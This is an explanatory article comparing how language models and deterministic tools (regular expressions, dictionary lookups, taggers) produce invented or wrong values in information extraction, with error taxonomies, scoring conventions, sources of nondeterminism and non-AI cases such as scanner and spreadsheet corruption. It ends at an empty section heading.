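# Invented values in information extraction: language models compared with deterministic tools

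## How rules, taggers and language models extract information

Information extraction turns free text into structured data, such as database rows. Companies use it to take amounts and dates from invoices, hospitals to take measurements from doctors' notes, and chemists to collect the properties of materials from journal articles. For decades the software for this consisted of hand-written rules and statistical programs that mark the relevant words in a text. Since about 2023 many developers have turned to large language models, which write out an answer instead of marking one and can therefore write a value that the document does not contain. The older tools make mistakes too, and a fair comparison has to begin with what each tool takes in and what it can return.

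Zhang, Lyjak and colleagues (2026), in *ExtractBench*, a test collection of 370 business documents, define the task as a function:

*f* : (document, schema) → (structured data, evidence)

The schema is the list of fields to fill. Each field has a name, a type (text, number, date) and a description in ordinary language of what belongs in it. One schema covers every document of a given type, even if two suppliers' invoices look very different. The structured data holds the values in the schema's format. If the document has no value for a field, the correct output is null, which explicitly marks the value as absent. The evidence is the place in the document where each value was found, which lets a person check it, though many systems return only the values.

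Null can be the most common correct answer in an extraction task. Morgado, Valdeira and colleagues (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Reliably Extract Physiology Index Values*, tested language models on 1,342 Portuguese reports of coronary angiography, an X-ray examination of the heart's arteries. Their schema has ten fields per report, covering two pressure indices in each of five vessel categories. Cardiologists take these measurements only where they see a narrowing they are unsure about, so null was the correct answer for 86.4% of the 13,420 fields.

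### Four kinds of field

Fields differ in how closely their values match the wording of the document. *Information Extraction*, a textbook chapter by Jurafsky and Martin (2025), distinguishes text that a program can take directly from the page from times, amounts and other concepts that need further processing. Its example is a news story about an airline fare increase. The amount, "$6", is a **copied** field because the database needs it exactly as it appears in the text. The effective date is a **normalised** field because the story gives only "Thursday", and a program has to work out the database value, 2006-10-26, from the date of the article. Normalisation also merges different names for one thing. *Automated Materials Data and Knowledge Extraction* (Sundaram, Prusty and Batra, 2026) gives an example from materials science: "LiCoO2", "lithium cobalt oxide" and "LCO" should all become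 the same entry.

Other fields take their value **from a fixed list**. Kwak, Alexeeva and colleagues (2025), in *Information Extraction from Conversation Transcripts*, filled in records about American farms from interviews with farmers. One field records whether a farm stores manure in lagoons or pits, and another records, as yes or no, whether it uses renewable energy. The farmer may not use the listed word in the interview.

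The value of an **inferred** field follows from the document only with the help of a rule or background knowledge. *Enhancing Information Extraction with Large Language Models*, by Alva Principe, Chiarini and Viviani, deals with Italian property auctions, whose notices do not always specify whether a property is land or a building. The instructions to the model include the rule that a property with a subunit number must be a building.

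The borders between these kinds are not sharp. *A multiview video–text model detects obstructive coronary stenosis* used a language model to convert verbal descriptions of narrowed arteries into percentages, with "moderate" becoming 50% and "severe" 70%. These percentages may not appear in the report, but a clinical convention supports them. On its own, a value's absence from the text is therefore weak evidence that the software invented it.

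### One report, four tools

Coronary reports make a good test case because, as *Large language models for structured cardiovascular data extraction* notes, doctors usually write them as semi-structured free text, with little standard wording. Here is an invented one, five lines long:

```
Coronary angiography, 3 May 26
Operator: R. Sousa
Left anterior descending artery: moderate narrowing, FFR 089
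Circumflex artery: slight irregularities
Conclusion: keep on tablets, no stent, review in six months
```

FFR is fractional flow reserve, a pressure-based index of how much a narrowing restricts the blood supply to the heart muscle. Lower values are worse, and a common threshold for a significant restriction, which most of the studies that *Non-invasive derivation of instantaneous free-wave ratio from invasive coronary angiography* surveys also used, is 0.80 or less. The doctor has typed "089" for 0.89, a slip that Morgado and colleagues found in real reports. The circumflex artery gets a description but no measurement. A schema for this report might have six fields:

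| Field | Kind | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | Copied | R. Sousa |
| Date of examination | Normalised | 2026-05-03 |
| FFR, left anterior descending | Normalised | 0.89 |
| FFR, circumflex | Normalised | null |
| Treatment (medication, stent or surgery) | Fixed list | medication |
| Does the narrowing significantly restrict flow? | Inferred | no |

Without any further processing, four kinds of tool could return the following from the five lines:

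| Field | Regular expression | Dictionary lookup | Tagger | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | R. Sousa | nothing, unless the name is on a staff list | R. Sousa | R. Sousa |
| Date | 3 May 26 | nothing | 3 May 26 | 2026-05-03 |
| FFR, left anterior descending | 089, or nothing | nothing | 089 | 0.89 |
| FFR, circumflex | nothing | nothing | nothing | null, or some number |
| Treatment | tablets | medication and stent | tablets | medication |
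| Restricts flow? | nothing | nothing | nothing | no |

A regular expression is a formula for a pattern of characters, written in what *PHENO-RAG*, a study of liver-cancer records, describes as a standardised pattern-matching language. The expression `FFR ([0-9.,]+)` matches the letters FFR, a space, and then one or more digits, points or commas. The round brackets mark the part to return. The program searches the third line until the pattern fits, then records that the bracketed part begins at character 58 and ends at character 60. It returns the source text between those positions, "089". Such a stretch of source text is called a span. Because a match is just a pair of positions, the expression can return only a span.

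Rules can still make many errors despite that guarantee. A stricter pattern, `FFR ([01]\.[0-9][0-9])`, matches only properly typed values, so it misses the measurement here. The looser pattern returns "089", which an ordinary conversion to a number turns into 89, a hundred times too high. Neither pattern specifies a vessel, so the looser one will also put 089 in the circumflex field unless the rule writer adds the vessel's name.

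Working rule systems therefore grow large. Alva Principe and colleagues wrote a grammar of interlocking rules for their auction notices, which identify a property by *foglio* (sheet), *particella* (parcel) and subunit. The rules had to cover spellings of *foglio* such as "fgl.", "f.lio" and "fg", as well as passages that are ambiguous even to a human reader. In "Foglio 60 particella 44, 45 sub 1, 2", it is unclear which subunit belongs to which parcel. A naive rule would return parcel 44 with subunit 1, so they added rules that exclude such passages. Dates need a further rule that attaches a calculation to the pattern. For "3 May 26", it would reorder the parts, turn the month into a number and supply the century.

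A dictionary lookup searches the text for phrases from a list and returns the entry paired with each phrase. If the list pairs "tablets" with medication and "stent" with stent, the lookup returns both entries for the conclusion of the sample report, and someone has to write another rule to handle the word "no". The word "medication" appears nowhere in the report, so a lookup can return a value that is not a span of the text, but only if someone has put that value in the list.

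The third tool, a statistical tagger, assigns a label to every word. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Sequence Labeling for Parts of Speech and Named Entities*, describe the standard scheme. B marks the first word of an item, I marks each later word of the same item, and O marks words outside any item. With *n* types of item there are 2*n* + 1 labels, so a tagger for persons, dates, vessels, measurements and treatments chooses among eleven. Leaving out the punctuation, the third line of the report becomes:

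| Left | anterior | descending | artery | moderate | narrowing | FFR | 089 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B-VESSEL | I-VESSEL | I-VESSEL | I-VESSEL | O | O | O | B-VALUE |

The tagger learns from sentences that people have labelled by hand. It uses clues such as the neighbouring words and the shape of the word itself (capitals, digits), so it can recognise "089" after "FFR" even if nobody foresaw the missing point. It outputs one label for each word of the input and cannot add new characters. A program then cuts out the labelled words, so every value returned is a span of the input, and the tagger is a copy-only tool like the regular expression. Linking 089 to the right artery takes a second step, either a rule or another trained classifier.

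A language model has no such restriction. It works on tokens, short pieces of text such as a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. The model uses the tokens so far to compute a probability for each possible next token. The program picks one, appends it, and repeats until the answer is complete. The temperature setting controls how random the choice is. At 0, the program picks the most probable token. Morgado and colleagues and Kwak and colleagues both chose 0, aiming to get the same output every time.

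The text that the model starts from is the prompt. For extraction it typically combines instructions, the definitions of the fields, perhaps a few worked examples, a template for the output and the document itself. All of this reaches the model as one stretch of text, which can cause trouble. Alva Principe and colleagues found an early version of their prompt producing property numbers from the worked example instead of the auction notice, and they responded by labelling the two texts "Input 1" and "Input 2". The template usually asks for JSON, a plain notation that pairs field names with values:

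```
{"operator": "R. Sousa", "date": "2026-05-03",
 "ffr_lad": 0.89, "ffr_circumflex": null,
 "treatment": "medication", "restricts_flow": "no"}
```

All six answers are correct, but only the first is a span of the report. The model corrected the typing error, rewrote the date, matched "tablets" to the list and applied the threshold in one pass, without a rule for any of these steps. It could also have put 0.92 in the circumflex field, which would be as well-formed as null, because it predicts likely text and nothing in the procedure requires a number to match a specific place in the source.

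### From rules to prompts

Hand-written rules were the earliest of the three methods. Jurafsky and Martin trace the rule-based analysis of text back to a parser built at the University of Pennsylvania in 1958–59, which used 14 rules to decide whether a word was a noun, a verb or another part of speech. Rules work well on the kinds of text they were written for but often work poorly on others. Sundaram and colleagues give the example of ChemDataExtractor, a rule-based program for chemistry papers. When researchers applied rules tuned on articles about organic materials to articles on inorganic chemistry and physics, the share of correct records fell from 90% to 66%.

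Trained taggers learn from labelled examples, so nobody has to anticipate the patterns in a text and write rules for them. Statistical taggers for names appeared in the late 1990s and neural ones in the 2010s, with later versions built on BERT, a network that represents each word according to the sentence around it. *Assessing Large Language Models for Structured Medical Order Extraction* (2025) describes much the same sequence for clinical notes. The work shifted from writing rules to labelling text. Sundaram and colleagues report that, for one materials database, experts labelled 800 abstracts by hand with seven types of item, after which the tagger could process 3.27 million abstracts. Adding an eighth type would generally mean labelling the abstracts again and retraining the tagger.

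A prompted model receives the schema together with the document, so users can change the task by editing the prompt. Zhang and colleagues ran the same systems, without tuning, on 67 document types, each with its own schema. *Data extraction methods for systematic review (semi)automation* (Schmidt, Finnerty Mutlu and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 117 publications on extracting data from clinical studies. It found that as language models came into use, authors tended to report results less well, especially quantitative ones, and the results became harder to reproduce.

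In practice, some systems combine older and newer methods. According to Jurafsky and Martin, commercial systems for recognising names often combine lists and rules with a smaller amount of machine learning. The language-model system that Kwak and colleagues built uses a hand-made keyword list to split each interview into topics.

### Precision, recall and F1

Plain accuracy is a poor score for this task. On the angiography reports of Morgado and colleagues, a program that returned null for every field would be right 86.4% of the time. Researchers therefore use two other measures. Precision is the share of returned values that are correct, and recall is the share of values in the source that the tool returned correctly. F1 combines them in their harmonic mean:

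F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The sample report has five values to find and one null. Suppose a cautious set of rules returns only the operator and the date, both correct. Its precision is 2/2, its recall 2/5 and its F1 0.57. A language model that gets all five values right but also writes 0.92 for the circumflex artery, which nobody measured, has a precision of 5/6, a recall of 5/5 and an F1 of 0.91. The language model's F1 is much higher, although it has put a false measurement in a patient's record.

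The scores depend on the scoring convention. Zhang and colleagues give credit for a correct null and count every single-valued field towards both precision and recall, so by their method the language model would score 5/6 on both measures and the cautious rules 3/6. Morgado and colleagues recommend giving precision more weight where no model is clearly ahead, because adding a measurement is a worse error than missing one. Sundaram and colleagues also tend to favour precision for materials databases, because a wrong entry goes unnoticed until someone checks it independently.

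## What counts as an invented value

An extracted value is invented if the document does not support it. A document supports a value if a competent reader who has only the document, the schema and the ordinary conventions of the subject could rule out the alternatives. In the sample angiography report, for example, the circumflex artery was not measured. If a language model writes 0.92 in the field for that measurement, it has invented the value, because the report is equally compatible with 0.75.

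This definition compares the value with the document and leaves aside how the model arrived at it. If the model writes 0.89 for the circumflex artery, the output does not reveal whether it copied the number from the line above or guessed it. Either way, 0.89 is the measurement of another artery in the same report, so the error is a misplacement. The sample report leaves room for all the main errors:

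| Field | Correct answer | Returned | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| FFR, circumflex | null | 0.92 | invention (and false fill) |
| FFR, circumflex | null | 0.89 | misplacement (and false fill) |
| FFR, left anterior descending | 0.89 | 0.93 | invention |
| FFR, left anterior descending | 0.89 | null | omission |
| FFR, left anterior descending | 0.89 | 89 | wrong normalisation |
| Date of examination | 2026-05-03 | 2026-03-05 | wrong normalisation |

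A false fill is any value in a field that should be null, wherever the value came from. Ringwald, Gandon and colleagues (2025) describe a false fill by invention in *Kastor*. They trained a small language model to extract names and dates of birth and death from the opening text of Wikipedia biographies. The model returned 1944 for a text about an American voice actress that contains no birth date. *Comprehensive testing of large language models for extraction of structured data* describes false fills by misplacement in pathology reports. The models often returned "pN1" (cancer has reached the lymph nodes) for reports that had no lymph node status but did contain "Pn1" (cancer has grown along a nerve).

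Wrong values also appear in fields that do have an answer. *Converting unstructured cardiac catheterization and echocardiography reports into structured data* counted errors in both kinds of field for the model BART-Large-CNN, excluding answers with very low confidence scores. In the echocardiography reports, the model filled a category that the report did not mention in 39 cases and replaced the correct value with a completely different one in 9. In the catheterisation reports, the counts were 15 and 33, so a test restricted to fields without an answer would have missed about two thirds of these errors. Neither count separates invented values from misplaced ones.

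Researchers often use "hallucination" for only some of these cases. Ferguson, Pennington and colleagues (2026), whose *ExtractBench* is a different benchmark from the one of the same name by Zhang and colleagues, apply the word to any value given for a field whose correct answer is null. Under that rule, "pN1" is a hallucination even though it came from a misread abbreviation on the page. An answer of 0.93 where the correct value is 0.89 is instead an "accuracy error", even though nobody measured 0.93.

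Separating invented values from wrong normalisations requires a convention, because strictly speaking nothing supports an FFR of 89 either. An error is a wrong normalisation if a faulty conversion of the right passage accounts for the whole value. If the conversion needs a piece that the document lacks, that piece is invented. For example, one of the biographies that Ringwald and colleagues used gives a date of death as "May 2014", and the model returned 2014-05-14. The biography supports only the year and month.

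The distinction matters in medical coding, where a real code for the wrong concept is a wrong normalisation, but a code that has never existed is an invention because no phrase could support it. In *Profiling Hallucinations in Frontier LLMs for Entity Linking to Medical Ontologies*, Born, Kambhatla and colleagues (2026) gave three models phrases from hospital discharge summaries and asked for the matching code in SNOMED CT, a catalogue of clinical concepts. Claude Opus 4.6 returned the right code 45.3% of the time, a code that did not exist in the current US edition 13.6% of the time, and a real code for something else 41.1% of the time. For GPT-5.2, the three shares were 29.8%, 14.3% and 55.9%. The shares of real but wrong codes are less certain than the shares of nonexistent ones, because many of the reference codes came from a commercial product of the researchers' own company, Emtelligent,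 whereas anyone can look up whether a code exists.

### Support and truth

An unsupported value can still be true. Research on machine-written summaries uses separate terms for support and truth. *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022) uses "faithfulness" for agreement with the source and "factuality" for agreement with the facts of the world. In an example from *FaithBench* (2024), the source passage states that water has a smell, so a summary that calls water odourless is factual but unfaithful. *Hallucinated but Factual! Inspecting the Factuality of Hallucinations in Abstractive Summarization* (2021) applies the distinction to each name in a summary in two steps. A name that a reader cannot infer from the source is a hallucination, and world knowledge then determines whether that hallucination is factual or non-factual.

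Definitions of "source" vary. *HalluLens* (2025) also distinguishes hallucination from factuality, but it counts the model's training data as part of the source, along with the user's input. That makes sense for a chatbot that answers from memory. In extraction, the user wants to know what a supplied document contains, so only that document counts as the source.

Truth plays no part in the formal definition either. Rogulsky, Popovic and Färber, in *The Effects of Hallucinations in Synthetic Training Data for Relation Extraction*, study the reverse task, in which a model receives facts and writes a text about them. A fact here is a triple, such as (Ted, lives in, New York). They define the hallucinations *H* as a set difference:

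*H* = *T*<sub>C</sub> ∖ *T*

*T* is the set of triples that the model received, and *T*<sub>C</sub> is the set that its text expresses. If the text adds that New York has 8.4 million inhabitants, that triple is in *H*, whether or not the figure is correct. For extraction, *T* is instead the set of triples that the document supports, and *T*<sub>C</sub> is the set that the model returns.

Any one text about a subject leaves out many true facts about it. Ringwald and colleagues took their reference values from DBpedia, a database built from Wikipedia, and searched for each value in the opening text of each person's article. They found 92% of the birth years but only 35% of the aliases. A model that returned every alias in DBpedia would mostly be adding facts from outside the text.

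*Ghost Entities*, a blog post by the company Scidonia, describes a similar case. GPT-5.4 extracted relationships from the Wikipedia article on large language models and cited a phrase as evidence for each one. For 169 of 231 relationships, the phrase did not support the claim. Many of these linked a paper to its author when the phrase contained only the title. One, for example, linked Tom B. Brown to "Language Models are Few-Shot Learners", which he did lead. The count is weak evidence of how often models add outside knowledge, because Scidonia checked each relationship against only the cited phrase, not the whole article. Wikipedia's references usually name the authors, so the article may support some of the 169 relationships even though the cited phrase does not.

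A value that the model adds is an extraction error even if it is true, because the database row should record only what the document contains. Suppose an auditor extracts the supplier's address from each invoice to compare it with the company register. If an invoice has no address and the model supplies the registered one from its training data, the addresses match and the auditor never learns that the invoice lacked one. Anyone who later checks the row against the invoice will not find the address there. If the training data is out of date, the model may supply an old address, which looks the same in the row as a correct one.

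Some users want values added from general knowledge. A sales team building a list of companies, for example, may prefer a probable country to an empty cell. The schema can then have two fields, "country stated in the document" and "country from general knowledge", so that users can tell them apart.

### Five borderline values

"Supported" can be read in three ways. Under the literal reading, the value's characters must appear on the page. Under the reading by meaning, a competent reader must take the text to express the value. Under the reading by inference, the value must follow from the text. People who disagree about whether a model invented a value are often disagreeing about which reading applies, and the description of the field can settle that in advance.

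The model returned "089" as 0.89, which the text supports only when read by meaning rather than literally. FFR is a ratio with a normal value of about 1, so a cardiologist would see that a decimal point is missing. Under the description "FFR as a decimal between 0 and 1; restore a missing decimal point", 0.89 is correct. A hospital that wants to know how often its doctors mistype measurements would instead write "exactly as typed", which makes 0.89 wrong.

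Expanding an abbreviation also depends on meaning, in this case on the conventions of the subject. In an angiography report, "LAD" can only be the left anterior descending artery. "MS" in a cardiologist's letter could be mitral stenosis (a narrowed heart valve) or multiple sclerosis. If the rest of the letter leaves both open, either expansion is an invention, even if it happens to be right. In Born and colleagues' study, most of the phrases that led to the most non-existent codes were abbreviations, many of them from blood tests, such as "MCH" and "RDW". A schema can list the accepted expansions and require any other abbreviation to be copied as written.

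Whether an inferred value counts as invented can depend on the field's description. An invoice may list items of €40 and €60 without a printed total. The items add up to €100, but the amount due may also include tax, delivery or a discount. €100 is a false fill if the description is "total printed on the invoice, otherwise null", but correct if it is "sum of the line items". Ringwald and colleagues handled a simpler inference with an explicit rule that a full date of birth also supports the year of birth. They used a program to apply the rule to the training data, so the model did not have to learn it.

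Suppose a customer's support ticket has the priority "high", and a model enters "frustrated" in the field for the customer's mood. None of the three readings covers this, because a calm customer can report a failed server. The priority makes frustration somewhat more likely, but that isn't enough to support the value, so "frustrated" is an invention. Defining the field as "the mood expressed in the customer's own words, otherwise null" rules it out. A company that wants a guess can call the field "likely mood" and state which clues to use.

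The last case is a name that a model silently corrects, such as "Mueler GmbH" to "Mueller GmbH". The corrected name counts as invented under the literal reading, and under the reading by meaning it is acceptable only if the document makes clear which company it refers to. A company with the unusual spelling may exist, in which case a payment to the corrected name would go to the wrong company. The schema can have one field for the name as printed and another for the matching entry in the supplier list. It can also allow for small differences where they do not matter. Ferguson and colleagues attach a comparison rule to every field, so that "ABC Corp" can match "ABC Corporation" while an identifier has to match exactly.

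### Error categories for entities and relations

Ringwald and colleagues sorted their model's wrong values into nine categories. Most of these correspond to an error defined above:

| Category | Example | Equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| Factual hallucination | birth year 1944, with no birth date in the text | invention |
| Abusive completion | "May 2014" becomes 2014-05-14 | invention of one part |
| Illogical and abusive completion | "7 october 2019" becomes "2019-october 2019" | wrong normalisation |
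| Wrong value | a rapper's legal name returned as his alias | misplacement |
| Mixed context error | "Stephen Ann Kennedy", from Stephen Edward Smith and Jean Ann Kennedy | invention from real parts |
| Incomplete context error | "Mariano Garchitorena" for "Mariano Garchitorena y Chereau" | right passage, too short |
| Larger context error | "Lenilson Batista de Jesús" for "Lenílson Batista" | right passage, too long |
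| Typographic minor issue | "Fran%C3%A7oise" for "Françoise" | wrong normalisation |
| Stuttered generation | "Mao Ichimichi Mao" | right value, partly repeated |

"Stephen Ann Kennedy" is the hardest of these to classify, because every word of the name appears in the text but the text mentions no such person. A first version of the model, trained only on biographies that filled all the required fields, produced many complete inventions, though misplaced values were more common. After the researchers added biographies with missing fields to the training data, completions such as 2014-05-14 became more common than complete inventions.

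Relations need the same care, because a false triple can consist entirely of real names. *Frugal Knowledge Graph Construction with Local LLMs* (2026) examined 50 errors by hand and found reversed relations, with "contains" instead of "part of". Another error listed Salzburg as a notable work of Mozart instead of his place of birth. The paper classes this as a "semantic hallucination", but by the definitions used here it is a misplacement, because Salzburg belongs in a different field.

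Several studies counted how many errors involved a value from outside the source. The table sets those shares beside the largest other category in each study:

| Study and tool | Value not in the source | Largest other category |
|---|---|---|
| Ning and colleagues, 12 tool variants together | 17% | 29%, a real number of the wrong kind |
| *ConstructCIE*, Llama 3.1 70B | 14.9% | 33.3%, a passage that annotators had not selected |
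| *ConstructCIE*, Qwen3.5 27B | 2.4% | 49.6%, the same |
| *ConstructCIE*, TagPrime-C (tagger) | 0% | 44.0%, the same |
| Zhan and colleagues, Llama 3.1 8B | 0% | 38.2%, right name but wrong type |
| Zhan and colleagues, BERT-MRC (older, non-generative model) | 0% | 45.5%, omission |

In *Optimizing Data Extraction from Materials Science Literature*, Ning, Li and colleagues (2025) extracted bandgaps, an electronic property of materials, from 200 papers. They labelled 265 errors as a material or value absent from the paper, 461 as a number that was not a bandgap, and 394 as a material for which the paper gave no bandgap. These counts cover only errors, so they do not show how often each tool went wrong. Three of the twelve variants, all running the old model Llama 2 13B, produced 63% of the wrong records, so the pooled counts are weak evidence about any better model.

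*ConstructCIE* (2026) used 530 building-site accident reports. It counted a passage as a hallucination if a program could not find it in the report, so a faithful paraphrase would also count. For the smallest model, Llama 3.2 3B, hallucinations rose from 28.8% to 87.4% of errors when the prompts dealt with each cause of the accident separately.

Zhan, Wang and Huang (2026) show in *Assessment of Generative Named Entity Recognition* that a generative model can extract names without inventing any. They trained Llama 3.1 8B to copy out news sentences with brackets around the names. One of their error categories covers names that are not in the text, illustrated by a made-up example in which "Milan" is added to a sentence about the football club Inter. Neither of the two models tested made this error. Llama's typical mistake was to label "Permian", in "Permian cash prices", as a place, although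 the annotation rules class adjectives formed from place names as miscellaneous.

In most of these results, putting real text in the wrong role is a more common error than inventing text. Normalisation errors, where the right passage is matched to the wrong standard term, can also be the largest category. In *Automatic genetic phenotype normalization from dysmorphology physical examinations*, the best system in a competition matched doctors' descriptions to a standard list of physical abnormalities. Of 105 errors, 45 paired the right passage with the wrong term, 36 were omissions and 24 reported a normal finding as an abnormality.

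Some values that look invented are correct but missing from the answer key. When Ringwald and colleagues checked their best model's extra values against the text, an average of 70 out of 103 were correct. *Medical Feature Extraction From Clinical Examination Notes* found the same problem in doctors' notes. One note recorded a patient's lack of breathlessness twice, but the annotators had marked only "negative shortness of breath". The model returned the other wording, "Denies dyspnea", and the scoring counted it as a hallucination.

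## What determinism does and does not guarantee

A deterministic tool is repeatable, meaning that it always returns the same output for the same input. A repeatable tool is not necessarily copy-only, meaning that every value it returns is a span of the input text. Even a tool with both properties can return incorrect values. For example, the looser regular expression for the sample angiography report has both properties, but it wrongly puts 089 in the circumflex field on every run.

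### Why a regular expression cannot invent text

In a text of *n* characters, a match is a pair of positions (*i*, *j*) with 1 ≤ *i* ≤ *j* ≤ *n*. The pattern determines which pair the program selects but adds no characters, so the extracted value cannot contain anything that is not in the input.

This argument does not depend on which field is being extracted, so it cannot show that the value belongs in that field. The third line of the sample report has 60 characters and so has 60 × 61 / 2 = 1,830 spans. Only one of them is the FFR measurement, and a badly written pattern could return any of the others.

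The guarantee also does not cover rules applied after the match. A rule that adds the century turns "3 May 26" into 2026-05-03, which is right for an examination but wrong for the birth date of a hundred-year-old patient. A rule that joins two matches could produce "Stephen Ann Kennedy", a non-existent person's name that Ringwald and colleagues' language model assembled from two real names.

Tools can be repeatable without being copy-only, and the reverse:

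| Tool | Repeatable | Copy-only | Possible error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regular expression that returns its match | yes | yes | 089 in the circumflex field |
| Trained tagger, same software and hardware | yes | yes | "26" labelled as a measurement |
| Program that copies out a randomly chosen word | no | yes | a different wrong word each time |
| Fuzzy dictionary lookup | yes | no | insulin, from the word "insulation" |
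| Language model that always picks the likeliest token, with exact arithmetic | yes | no | 0.92 for the circumflex artery on every run |
| The same model on a shared server | no | no | 0.92 on some runs and null on others |

Copying does not depend on hand-written rules. The tagger, for example, learns from training data, but even if it has learned a poor pattern, its wrong answers are still spans copied from the source text.

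A fuzzy lookup accepts any word that is close enough to an entry in a list, which helps with typing errors and grammatical endings. For example, *Balancing Natural Language Processing Accuracy and Normalisation in Extracting Medical Insights* (Tworek, Bargieł and colleagues, 2025) counted a word in Polish hospital notes as a drug if its similarity to an entry in a drug database was at least 80 out of 100. One common similarity score doubles the number of letters that two words share in the same order and divides the result by their combined length. "Insulation" and "insulin" share seven letters and have 17 between them, so they score 2 × 7 / 17, or 82 out of 100. With the same threshold, a lookup that returns the database entry would report insulin for a child whose notes mention the insulation of the family home. The program would produce this invented value every time it processed those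 notes.

With exact arithmetic, a language model at temperature 0 would always give the same answer to the same prompt. However, the document may not support the most probable token. If the model gives the start of "0.92" a higher probability than null, it will begin to write 0.92 on every run. Getting the same answer several times is therefore no evidence that the value is in the document.

### Why answers vary at temperature 0

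In practice, language models are often not even repeatable. Piccioli, Santin and colleagues (2026), in *From Judgments to Issues*, used DeepSeek V3 to extract legal questions and citations from Italian tax-court judgments. They set the temperature to 0 and fixed the random seed, a number that makes random choices repeatable, but identical inputs still gave different outputs.

To measure the variation, they processed 50 judgments twice and had a tax-law expert match up the results. The two runs produced 78 and 83 legal questions, of which 63 appeared in both. Within those 63, the runs listed 233 and 259 citations. The table gives the agreement as F1, next to the agreement between two human experts and between the model and each expert:

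| Comparison | Legal questions | Citations |
|---|---|---|
| Two runs of the model | 78.3% | 73.2% |
| Two human experts | 88.1% | 97.1% |
| Model and human expert | 72.7–83.6% | 73.8–74.8% |

Two runs of the model agreed with each other about as well as the model agreed with the experts. The citation figures are not fully comparable, because a filter removed fabricated citations before the comparison with the experts but not before the comparison between runs. Each run fabricated different citations, so filtering them would have raised the agreement between runs. Some of the remaining disagreement comes from the difficulty of matching questions that the runs worded differently. Even so, 7 of the 63 shared questions had no citation in common.

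Piccioli and colleagues sent their requests to outside providers, so their results cannot isolate the cause. Research on how servers run language models suggests that the cause is a combination of rounding and how servers group requests. Computers store numbers with a limited number of digits, so (*a* + *b*) + *c* can differ from *a* + (*b* + *c*), as *LLM-42* (2026) explains. With three significant digits, for example, (1000 − 1000) + 1.23 is 1.23, but 1000 + (−1000 + 1.23) is 1, because the sum in parentheses, −998.77, is rounded to −999. Language models use more digits, but they add up long lists of numbers for every token.

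Rounding would give the same result each time if the order of addition never changed. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) makes this point, drawing on work by He and colleagues at Thinking Machines Lab. The order changes because a server processes several customers' requests together in a batch, and the routines on its graphics processors (GPUs) can add numbers in a different order for a different batch size. A user who sends the same prompt twice cannot control how many other requests arrive at the same time.

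The resulting differences are tiny and usually harmless, but, as *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) explains, they can change which token the model picks when the two most probable ones are almost tied. In the circumflex field, for example, null might be slightly more probable than "0" when the request runs alone and slightly less probable when it runs in a larger batch. The rest of the output can then change too. *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026) cites research in which the number and type of GPUs and the precision of the arithmetic also changed the answers of models that always picked the most probable token.

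Developers can remove this variation, but doing so slows the model down. Thinking Machines Lab wrote routines that add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. According to *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026), 1,000 runs of the model Qwen3-8B with these routines gave identical outputs, with a throughput slowdown of about 61.5%. The developers of SGLang, a program for running language models, later reduced the slowdown to about 34%. *LLM-42* proposes generating text the fast way, verifying it and redoing any part that fails, which mainly slows the requests that need repeatable answers. Both methods make a model repeatable without making it copy-only, so if Qwen3-8B invents a measurement with the modified routines, it will invent the same one in all 1,000 runs.

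### False content without a language model

A copy-only tool copies from the text it receives, which may differ from the text on the original page. Errors can enter when a machine scans the page, when a program turns the image into text, or, after extraction, when another program stores the result. Ordinary software has produced false content at each of these stages.

In July 2013 the German computer scientist David Kriesel found that a Xerox WorkCentre had changed the floor areas on a construction plan. His account, *Xerox scanners/photocopiers randomly alter numbers in scanned documents*, describes a scan that labelled a room as 14 square metres, although it was much larger than the room of about 22 square metres next to it. In a cost table, 65 had become 85. That error was noticed because the numbers in such tables usually run in ascending order.

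The scanner had replaced parts of the image. It had not misread any characters, because text recognition was switched off. To save space, the software stored one copy of image patches that it judged identical and reused that copy across the page. When it wrongly matched a 6 with an 8, the scan showed a clear, well-formed 8 where the original had a 6. If text recognition were then run on the scan, a regular expression applied to the output would return the wrong number, and checking that number against the scan would seem to confirm it.

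Of the two models Kriesel tested on the plan, the WorkCentre 7535 always made the same errors, whereas the 7556 produced different numbers in three runs. Kriesel does not explain the difference. One possible reason is that a scanner never captures exactly the same pixels twice, so even deterministic software would receive a new input each time. In response to the case, the numerical analyst Nicholas Higham added scanning and photocopying to the sources of error in data in his blog post *A New Source of Data Errors* (2014).

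The phrase "vegetative electron microscopy" is an example of an error made in converting an image to text. No such technique exists, but Snoswell, Witzenberger and El Masr (2025), in *A weird phrase is plaguing scientific papers*, counted 22 papers that contain the phrase. They traced it to two articles from the 1950s, printed in two columns. The digitising process had joined "vegetative" in one column to "electron" in the other.

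The scans are good evidence that the digitised articles contain false text, but they do not show how the phrase got into later papers. When Retraction Watch (2025) first reported the case, the software engineer Alexander Magazinov only speculated that the merged columns were the source. Most of the papers had authors from Iran, and the Farsi words for "scanning" and "vegetative" differ by a single dot. Snoswell and colleagues think a translation error explains two of the papers, from 2017 and 2019. The merged columns are enough to cause an extraction error. A regular expression that returns "electron microscopy" with the word before it would return the false phrase from the digitised article. That value would be a span of the input even though the printed page never contained it.

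Spreadsheets can damage a value that a tool has extracted correctly. In *Mistaken Identifiers*, Zeeberg, Riss and colleagues (2004) found that Microsoft Excel had converted some gene names to dates, which their gene-analysis programs then rejected as unknown. DEC1, a gene linked to cancer of the oesophagus, had become "1-DEC". At least 30 gene names were at risk, and nobody could recover the original name from the converted cell. *Gene Updater* notes that the databases do not recognise entries such as "SEP-01", so the affected genes can drop out of later analyses.

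*Gene name errors* (Abeysooriya, Soria and colleagues, 2021) reports that of 11,117 genomics papers from 2014 to 2020 that came with gene lists in Excel files, 3,436 (30.9%) had at least one damaged gene name. This is the share of papers affected, and the share of names that were wrong could be far lower.

Most of these errors are wrong normalisations, but some contain an invented part. Ziemann, Eren and El-Osta (2016), in *Gene name errors are widespread in the scientific literature*, found the gene name SEPT2 converted to "2006/09/02", although nothing in the name supports the year 2006. Excel adds the current year to a date that lacks one, so the same name typed a year later would probably have become a different date. Language settings can also change the result. Abeysooriya and colleagues found AGO2 converted to "Aug-02", probably by a version of Excel set to a language such as Italian,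 in which August is *agosto*. A spreadsheet is guaranteed to repeat a conversion only if the system date, settings and software version are the same, as well as the typed text.

### Finding and fixing errors that recur

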